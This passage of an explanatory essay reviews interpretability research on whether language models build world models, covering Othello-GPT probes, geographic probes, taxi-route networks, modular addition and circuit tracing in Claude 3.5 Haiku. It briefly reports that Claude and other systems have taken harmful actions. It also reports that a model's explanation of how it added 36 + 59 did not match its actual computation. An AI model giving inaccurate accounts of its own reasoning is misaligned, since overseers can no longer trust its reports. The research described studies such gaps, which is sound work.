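The top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of black's four possible first moves, and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

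They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer. A nonlinear probe is itself a small network. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
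| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

An error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square per board. The row for random weights, which is an untrained network, is the control. If the nonlinear probe had been computing the board by itself from traces of the moves, it should also have done well on the untrained network, which contains such traces. But it did hardly better there than the linear probe.

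The most important part of the experiment was the board editing, which went like this:

1. Give the network an unfinished game and let a probe read the board from the activations.
2. Pick one square and choose a new state for it, for example black instead of white.
3. Adjust the activations in small steps until the probe reports the altered board.
4. Repeat the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also draw on information from before the edit and would partly undo it.
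5. Compare the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Compared with the altered board, the predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without editing and 0.12 with it. Li and colleagues repeated the test with boards that no legal game can produce, and editing reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Memorised games can't easily explain the second result, because no game in the training data could have led to those boards.

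Othello-GPT thus meets the causal condition, and the control with random weights supports the learned condition. Its model of the board also looks emergent, since the task is to produce legal moves and many different board positions allow the same moves.

### The board as "mine" and "yours"

If only a nonlinear probe could find the board, a sceptic could still suspect that the probe was computing part of it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of that doubt by asking whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white.

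A linear probe for black and white had been right about 75% of the time. With the new labels, a linear probe on the same network was right up to 99.6% of the time. Some arithmetic explains the difference. Write owner = +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and turn = +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

colour = owner × turn

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, and no weighted sum gives this product. The information about colour was in the network all along, but in a form suited to a game in which both players follow the same rules.

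Editing also became simpler, because Nanda and colleagues added a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations in every layer instead of adjusting them step by step. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding an "empty" vector erased a disc from the board, and the network then predicted moves as though nobody had played there, with 0.02 errors.

They also found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often had the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. This is unexpected if the network works out legal moves from the board, because it would then need the board first. They suggest that late in the game, when most squares are full, the network also uses simpler methods that don't need the whole board. It still used its internal board in late positions, because editing that board cut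 the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

Other researchers have repeated the work. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports linearly encoded information about the board even in a single-layer network, although this information affected the networks' output only in certain layers and at certain points in a game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report matching the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

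### Colours and directions

A record of the moves in an Othello game completely determines the board, whereas ordinary text describes the world incompletely and often wrongly. Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is therefore more relevant to the dispute, but less clear-cut.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared how language models represent colour words with how people see colours. In CIELAB, a standard colour space, each colour has three coordinates, and the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. The researchers took the 18 most common colour terms from a study in which 51 Americans had named 330 colour samples. They checked whether terms for similar-looking colours had similar vectors in BERT and two related models, none of which had processed images.

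BERT's vectors for colour terms partly matched human vision in which colours they placed close together. The correlation between the two similarity rankings (Kendall's τ) was about 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. For two pairs of colour terms picked at random, the rankings therefore match on which pair is more alike about (1 + 0.24)/2, or 62%, of the time. The correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

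Simple word counts did nearly as well as BERT, however. Abdou and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict CIELAB coordinates, and subtracted the score the same probes got with shuffled colours. BERT scored 0.76, while vectors that only recorded which words occur within one to three words of each colour term scored 0.70 to 0.72. So most of the structure was already in the statistics of neighbouring words, and the model only had to preserve it.

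This result weakens the case for a learned world model, but it also complicates the sceptics' argument. The surface claim contrasts statistics about word forms with knowledge of the world. Statistics about colour words, however, reflect the world, because people use "violet" and "purple" in similar contexts partly because the colours look similar.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested something very close to Michael's sequel to the octopus story, in which the octopus learns to use "lavender" after somebody points out a few other colours. They gave GPT-3 prompts with small grids of zeros containing a single 1, each labelled with a direction, such as "northeast" for a 1 in the top right corner. GPT-3 then had to name directions that the prompt had not shown. For colours, the prompt paired names with numerical codes, mainly for shades of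 red, and the test used shades of blue.

GPT-3 could have seen such grids and codes on the web, so the researchers ran two controls. In the first, they rotated the whole domain, so that the label "north" went with east, "east" with south and so on. Rotation preserves the relations between the directions, so someone who is told that east is north will infer that west is south. In the second, they assigned the names at random, which destroys these relations.

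| GPT-3's correct answers | True world | Rotated | Random | Guessing within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

These scores are low, and the marking was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". But GPT-3 scored nearly the same on the true and rotated worlds, which suggests that it was using the relations between the words and not remembered grids. The GPT-2 models in the study mostly scored no better than guessing on directions, so the ability seems to have come with scale. The result shows that a few examples can connect a text-only model's words to a simple world outside ordinary prose, which Bender had allowed in principle when she wrote about a "toe hold". It does not show a world model in the sense defined above,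 because Patel and Pavlick looked only at the models' answers.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for an internal map in Meta's Llama 2 models. They ran tens of thousands of names and headlines through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude, or the date associated with each person, work or headline. They report the results as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York City. It was 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. Nonlinear probes were hardly any better.

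They also raised a good objection to their own result. The network might have no map and encode only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn from its training examples that places in France have a latitude of about 46 degrees and put every French town at the centre of France, so the geography would come from the probe rather than the network.

To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on all countries except one and tested them on the missing country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would score 0.5. The largest model scored 0.07 when the probes' training data included the country and 0.16 when it did not. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other places but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee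 and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has its own map, which the probe has to convert into human coordinates. They add that features for regions that cross national borders could produce the same pattern.

Their evidence that the model uses the representation is weaker than the evidence in the Othello work. They found a neuron in a smaller Llama 2 model whose activity varied with the release dates of artworks. Fixing that activity at different values changed the decade the model predicted after prompts of the form "… was written in 19". This is causal evidence, but only for one neuron and one kind of sentence. They conjecture that such representations form part of a fuller model of the world, but say explicitly that they have not shown this.

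Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite this study as an example that may fail the learned condition. Statistics about neighbouring words already contain rough geography, so a linear map found in the network could already have been present in the text. Gurnee and Tegmark had noted that earlier studies of such statistics covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Settling the question would require training the same probes on word counts for the same tens of thousands of places.

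Later studies have added detail without closing that gap. *More than Correlation* (2023) found coordinates of cities in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalyzed the 2023 data with a more flexible method, which searches for smooth functions of the year that a linear probe can predict instead of training a probe to predict the year itself. In the smallest Llama 2 model, this method found several such functions for release dates, so the representation of time is richer than a single line from early to late.

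### A good route planner with an incoherent map

A probe can find a state in a network even when the network treats that state inconsistently. Vafa, Chen and colleagues showed this with driving directions in Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They computed routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and trained transformers on the resulting lists of turns. They trained some on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with random variations in street length, and some on random drives.

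The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. But checking single turns is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each holding up to 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because the columns are almost never full.

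They therefore tested longer continuations. In a town with a square grid of streets, "east, north" and "north, east" lead to the same corner, so any directions that are legal after one must be legal after the other. If a model accepts "north, north, west" after one and rejects it after the other, it is treating one corner as two, which is a compression error. Two different corners may both allow a turn to the north, even if one of the streets ends at a river after a single block. Testing only the next turn would not distinguish these corners, but testing "north, north" would, because it is legal at only one of them. A model that accepts it at both has made a distinction error.

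| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the current corner | One corner treated as one | Distinguishing directions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with variations | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random drives | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The researchers then drew the street map implied by the routes from the network trained on random drives. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors do not explain the false streets.

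The incoherence caused failures when the networks had to handle detours. In one test, researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. When this happened at 1% of turns, the share of valid trips from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 66%. At 10% of turns, it fell to 6%. The network trained on random drives still completed 51% of its trips when it was diverted at 75% of turns.

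Some of this reflects the training data, because a network that learns only from shortest routes never has to recover from a wrong turn. The low scores for distinguishing directions are also partly unfair, since the network loses marks for rejecting legal but roundabout routes that it had never seen. The compression errors are harder to excuse, because the best way from a corner to a destination does not depend on how the driver reached that corner.

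Vafa and colleagues applied their test to the two original versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well on both measures, while the one trained on championship games did badly. These results support the claim that Othello-GPT tracks the board, but only for the version with more varied training. The training text of ordinary language models may well be more like championship games than random ones, since people write with a purpose and leave out most of what they could have written. If so, the results would weaken the case that those models build an internal model of the world.

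They also tested ordinary models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete description. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further statements were allowed were consistent only 21% of the time.

### Orbits without gravity

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has discovered the law behind it. Accurate prediction is possible without knowing that law. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' orbits very accurately by describing them as ellipses, before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity.

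The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer to predict the next positions. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law this force is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The idea is that a learner with the right model of a domain should need only a few examples to get the rest right. Its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to extend examples in one way and not in another, should favour answers that fit the model.

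The predicted forces were inaccurate. To see what rule the network was following, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses and distances recovered Newton's law every time.

Force is a somewhat awkward target for this test because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. The orbits therefore contain little information about that mass, which is one of the factors in the formula. But this cannot fully explain the results, because three of the five formulas leave out distance, which is in the data.

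*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the network failed, and its subtitle points to the learner's inductive biases. This fits an earlier result that Vafa and colleagues cite, in which a different type of network recovered the law of gravitation after its designers built Newton's laws of motion into it. The 2026 paper describes the original network as failing to develop internal representations of forces. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the experiment tested how the network generalized from new examples and did not look for forces inside it. Still, it is fair to conclude that a network can predict almost perfectly without a usable grasp of the law, at least if it is this size and trained this way.

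### Othello-GPT as a collection of local rules

The 2025 study also returned to Othello. After further training to output the complete board, a network often produced a wrong board that still allowed exactly the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to find the legal moves, and tend not to distinguish between boards that allow the same moves. In their test of how networks generalize from new examples, a transformer trained on Othello did no better than one that started from random weights.

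*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar view by studying the computations inside Othello-GPT. On this reading, the network updates the board using many narrow rules rather than a general procedure. A made-up example would be "if the last move was E3, E4 was the opponent's, and E5 is mine, then E4 has changed hands". A separate rule would cover the same pattern one column further along.

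This reading is largely compatible with the original one. The heuristics explain how the network works out the board, while the editing experiments show that the result affects its predictions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that Othello-GPT uses many brittle heuristics alongside its world model. The tests of new tasks instead measure how readily further training makes use of the board, and a network that contains the state of every square can still be slow to apply it to a new question.

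Which reading is correct matters for unfamiliar cases. Someone who knows the rule for trapping discs can play on a board of any size, but a collection of rules about particular squares would be useless on a larger board. It may also have gaps on the usual board, in positions that were rare in training.

### Whether a world model would be enough for understanding

Some researchers, including Andrew Ng, have taken Othello-GPT as evidence that language models understand the world to some extent. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that a world model is not enough for human-level understanding. They give three cases in which they think tracking states and how they change does not amount to understanding. They do not claim that AI systems cannot understand.

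The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter describes a thought experiment in which somebody builds a computer from dominoes that spring back up after they fall, and arranges them to test whether a number is prime. They set up 641 dominoes as the input and push the first. A domino on the path that signals a divisor never falls. Tracking every domino can explain this only by the fact that its neighbours never fell either, whereas a person would want the explanation that 641 is prime.

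Their second case is mathematical proof. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still feel they have not understood it until they see why the steps come in that order. The last case, from the philosopher Karl Popper, is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. A student can picture the jumps correctly and still miss the point of the theory, which Bohr devised to explain why atoms emit light only at specific frequencies.

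A world model could be defined to include more abstract states, such as "641 is prime", but Gupta and Pruthi argue that this defence makes the idea empty. If researchers may add any state they like, including the purpose of a proof or the history of a theory, no failure of understanding could count against the presence of a world model.

That answer works against someone who adds states after the fact, but not against someone who names the state in advance. A probe or an intervention can refute the claim "This network represents whether the number is prime, and uses it." The three cases do show that it matters which states a network represents. Finding the positions of the discs in Othello-GPT, for example, gives no reason to think that it represents anything about why a player would want a corner.

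Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw a more generous conclusion from similar considerations. They treat tracking the state of the world as one level of understanding, above having concepts and below grasping the principles that connect many facts. They also hold that a single model can use mechanisms from every level at once, along with shallow heuristics that involve no understanding.

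### What the world-model claim can still mean

As a universal statement, the claim that such networks never draw on an internal model is false of Othello-GPT. A defender could say that a network for a board game is not a language model in the relevant sense. The case then rests on models of ordinary text, where probes have found plenty of structure but the studies described here contain few interventions. (Research on circuits in large models has added more.)

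Several narrower claims remain open or are well supported. One is that language models have only patchy world models. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems is "local" world models, which work for some kinds of input and are not used for others. If so, there is no single answer to whether a chatbot has a world model, and researchers have to ask about one domain at a time.

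A language model can also produce excellent answers from an incoherent internal model of the world. The taxi networks are a clear example, and GPT-4's inconsistency in the seating puzzles suggests that the problem is not confined to small networks. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of December 2026, so it is unknown how far the problem persists in them.

None of this evidence refutes Salvaggio's reading of the 2021 passage, that a language model lacks contact with the present state of our world. Othello-GPT tracks the board implied by its list of moves, so if somebody records a move incorrectly, it will track a board that differs from the real one.

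## What researchers found inside the models

A probe can show that Othello-GPT's activations contain the state of the board, but not how the network computed it from a list of moves. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to learn this by tracing the computation from input to output. Their work matters to the dispute because it may reveal whether a correct answer came from a memorised string, a rough rule of thumb or a general procedure.

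### Addition on a circle

Some of the clearest results come from a network small enough for researchers to analyze by hand. Its only task was modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero at a fixed point, like the hours on a clock. If that point is 113, then 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. In 2023 Neel Nanda, who also worked on Othello-GPT, and four colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on examples of these sums without giving it the rule.

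Beckmann and Queloz describe what happened. The network soon got all the sums in its training data right but did badly on others, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums shot up to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a sudden jump "grokking". (One of them had discovered it by forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation.)

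Nanda's team found that the trained network treats numbers as positions on a circle. For 55 + 71, the calculation goes like this:

1. Convert each number n into an angle of 360° × n/113. The angle is about 175.2° for 55 and 226.2° for 71.
2. Represent each angle by its cosine and sine. These are −0.997 and 0.083 for 55, and −0.692 and −0.722 for 71.
3. Combine them using two trigonometric identities, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are 0.750 and 0.662.
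4. Compare this point on the circle with the position of every possible answer. Each answer's score is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they coincide and lower otherwise.

Step 3 gives the cosine and sine of 41.4°, which is the position of 13. The original angles add up to 401.4°, but cosines and sines repeat every 360°, so the network gets the same values as for 41.4° without subtracting 113.

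The cosine hardly changes near its peak, so the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 13. The network therefore does the same calculation on five circles, with the numbers going round at different speeds, and adds up the scores. The table shows how this helps, using three speeds picked for illustration.

| Possible answer | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
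| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.61 | 1.38 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 2.86 |
| 69 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The fast circle separates 13 from 14, and the slowest rules out 69. With only three circles, 16 still comes close, so more circles help.

At various points in training, Nanda's team switched off the parts of the network that carry out the circle method, and in a separate test switched off everything else. The tests showed that the method had developed gradually, well before the jump in accuracy. The jump came when a penalty on large weights, which was part of the training program, removed the memorised answers. Without that penalty, the networks did not make the jump.

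This is a well-understood case of a transformer replacing memorised answers with a general procedure. But a model trained on the web has far more to learn than this network's single task, and far more capacity to memorise answers.

Some evidence suggests that larger models use similar methods. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reports a finding by Feucht and colleagues about the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model converts June to 6 and computes 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers turn the 14 into February. It does the addition with the same 28 neurons that it uses for ordinary sums, although it could have used a circle with twelve positions. These neurons also work with circles, which repeat after 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps.

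### How to trace a large model

Taking a whole commercial model apart by hand is not feasible. It has billions of weights, and many of its neurons respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that replaces the neurons with units that are easier to interpret. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their method has six steps:

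1. Train a substitute for part of the model. Besides attention, each transformer layer contains a block of neurons that processes each token separately. The substitute, called a transcoder, learns to reproduce the output of these blocks using units called features. Training penalises it for errors and for using many features at once, so only about a hundred are active per token. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
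2. Run a prompt through the model with the substitute in place. Copy the attention patterns from the original model and add correction terms wherever the substitute is inaccurate, so that the output is exactly the same.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution of feature s to feature t is aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is how active s is and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
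4. Remove the features and connections that hardly affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, at the cost of explaining 20% less of the model's behaviour.
5. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones together.
6. Suppress or boost features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

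The last step is essential because the substitute may reach the same output in a different way from the original. Circuit tracing can reveal steps that nobody thought to look for, because it starts from the model's answer and works back through whatever contributed to it. With a probe, researchers must choose in advance which fact to look for, such as the colour of a disc.

### From Dallas to Austin

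Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by recalling a similar sentence it had memorised, or by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

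The graph contained a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The shortcut ran from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues then tested the two-step route in the original model:

| Change to the activations | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
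| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gives words that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a separate prompt about Oakland. Swapping them in is the most informative test, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas, and a memorised sentence about Dallas cannot explain the answer "Sacramento".

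This counts against the claim that a language model's text never draws on an internal model of the world. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented which state was under discussion, and when researchers changed that representation, the answer changed as predicted. Haiku is also an ordinary language model, unlike Othello-GPT. But the experiment covers only one small piece of geography, and the shortcut shows that association also contributed to the answer.

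### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also had the model complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, since it produces one token at a time.

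To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed them and boosted a feature for "green". This change altered the last word of the line, but only when made at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced words leading up to the rhyme, such as "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

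So a model that outputs one token at a time can still prepare for a word several tokens ahead, though it may not always do so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, but their method may have missed some.

### Two paths to 95

For 36 + 59, the graph showed an approximate path and an exact one working in parallel. The approximate path estimated the answer at around 92. The exact path used only the last digits to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The answer, 95, is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

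The exact path depends on a memorised table of single-digit sums, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such an intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is positive. Call this total f(x, y) for the sum x + y. Since x and y contribute to it separately,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If a feature detected the answer 5 directly, both totals on the left would be positive. At least one total on the right would also have to be positive, so the feature would respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 as well. Features for particular pairs of digits avoid this problem.

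Tests on the original model mostly confirmed the two paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

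The best sign that the mechanism is general is that it also appears in text with no plus sign and no request for a calculation. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model correctly predicted the year 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

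In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in language models less flatteringly, as a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of narrow rules. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Nikankin's team found that the rules in Llama 3 respond only to a limited range of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues say their own results broadly agree with this. Crude rules can still combine to give exactly the right answer, as "somewhere near 92" and "ends in 5" do. Whether such a collection counts as a general procedure depends on how many sums it covers, which tracing a single sum can't show.

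When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it gave the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But it had used the same parallel features as before. They think the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add in a separate process. A chatbot's account of how it reached an answer is therefore weak evidence, for either side of the dispute, about what happened inside it.

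### Levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models have something comparable to understanding. They start from a view that many philosophers share, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and they distinguish three levels according to what a network connects:

| Level | What the network has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One representation that unites many descriptions of the same thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
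| State of the world | Connections between representations that match the facts, and may change with the situation | A link from Michael Jordan to basketball, or Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | A compact circuit that does the work of many memorised facts | The circle method for modular addition |

The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in 2024. It responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the feature does more than accompany talk about the bridge, because it also affects what the model writes. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it produced the answer "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

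Lindsey and colleagues found further support for the conceptual level by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the circuit, 20 were active in all three languages. Replacing "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in each language. The languages use different words, and Chinese uses a different script, so patterns of word forms occurring together in any one language can't explain the result.

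The principled level is harder to defend as a kind of understanding. A pocket calculator also contains a compact circuit that adds any two numbers within its range, and few people would say that it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network learned its circuit in training while an engineer designed the calculator's, but it is unclear why a circuit's origin should affect what either device understands now. They do accept that, because the circuit is fixed after training, having it is no evidence that a model can work out a new principle for a new kind of problem.

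### Many mechanisms side by side

In their 2026 paper, Queloz and Beckmann focus less on the levels and more on how many mechanisms work at once. They compare a language model to a trial in which a new jury arrives every morning and finds only the notes that earlier juries left. The juries stand for the network's layers and the notes for its activations. Some jurors have real expertise, others judge witnesses by their manner, and on the last day the jury has to deliver a single verdict. Queloz and Beckmann call this coexistence of mechanisms "polyphony", echoing the philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin's account of Dostoevsky's novels, in which many independent voices speak and no single authorial view governs them.

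They think people wrongly assume that a model's understanding of a subject must be in one place. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) searched for the connections GPT-2 needs for a task. It repeated the search while penalising connections it had already used, and across twenty searches it found several circuits that had little overlap and could each do the task. So if a researcher finds a good circuit and the model then answers without it, another good circuit may have taken over. Similarly, a model that uses a crude heuristic may still have a sound method, because the heuristic may be part of one, as in 36 + 59.

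On this view, a wrong answer is also poor evidence that a model lacks the relevant ability. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment on balancing brackets in which models failed because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. They also reinterpret the Manhattan taxi networks, which Vafa and colleagues had judged to have an incoherent map. In forthcoming work with André Freitas, they report recovering an accurate map from the activations of one such network. They trace its errors to a different part of the network, where the signal for the taxi's position on the map is too weak. If that holds up, the network had an accurate map but did not use it reliably. Vafa and colleagues' practical conclusion would still stand, since such a network cannot be trusted with detours.

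A model can also give right answers for the wrong reasons. A version of GPT-2 trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative did so reliably, but it partly used the actors' names. Replacing a name with one that usually appeared in the opposite kind of review often reversed the classification.

Queloz and Beckmann therefore propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer is produced by "sound circuitry", meaning internal structure that reflects the parts of the subject that matter for the task. The model must contain such circuitry and apply it correctly to the case, and the circuitry must determine the output. They illustrate this with a medical case that Lindsey and colleagues traced. Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. Before it answered, features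 for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, were active, although the prompt did not name the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits an alternative diagnosis.

This proposal explains how one model can be both impressively competent and absurdly wrong. It also means that behaviour alone can no longer settle much, because someone who says that a model understands medicine can attribute any mistake to good circuitry that was inactive, misapplied or overridden. Queloz and Beckmann think that tests with unfamiliar cases still give useful hints, but firm evidence requires looking inside the model.

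### How much the methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even in those they captured just a small part of what the model was doing.

The substitute's predictions also often differ from the original's. Without corrections, the largest transcoder for a small test model matched that model's top prediction on about half of a set of prompts that excluded easy cases. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In the experiment on opposites, one important step seems to work by changing where the model attends, so the graphs could not show it.

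Some of the interventions are weaker evidence than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues hold activations fixed during a test in a way that guarantees certain effects on other features will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. To produce these, they sometimes had to push features well beyond their normal range, and the swap from opposites to synonyms took six times the usual activity. A network altered this much may not behave as it does in ordinary use.

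Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe more general problems by comparing the field with neuroscience. For example, if scientists briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, its singing breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The singing broke down because the sudden silencing disturbed other regions that normally work with the silenced one. Similarly, later parts of a language model can partly make up for a component that researchers have removed. When an intervention changes the output, researchers can therefore conclude that the component matters, but not what it does.

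To find out what a part of a model does, Hu and colleagues recommend deriving specific predictions from its proposed role and testing them. By that standard, the switch from Texas to California is good evidence, because the proposed role predicted only "Sacramento". The last-digit test is weaker evidence, because the prediction held for one number and failed for the other.

Hu and colleagues also question the choice of units. Researchers can divide a network's activity into features in more than one way, and training the same kind of tool twice may produce different individual features. A mechanism may be stable only at a more general level, such as a procedure that several different sets of components carry out. This fits the finding that GPT-2 has several circuits for one task, so a diagram of particular features is at best one description of what the network did.

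### The turn away from complete explanation

The largest teams have changed their goals. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. In 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported a similar change at Anthropic. His team, which had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

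Lindsey gives practical reasons. Claude and other systems have taken harmful actions that need investigating, and newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. He also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, whereas translating internal activity into text is going better. One of the team's newer tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that more reliably detects the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. Such tools can show that a model was representing Texas, but like probes, they don't trace how it got from there to Austin.

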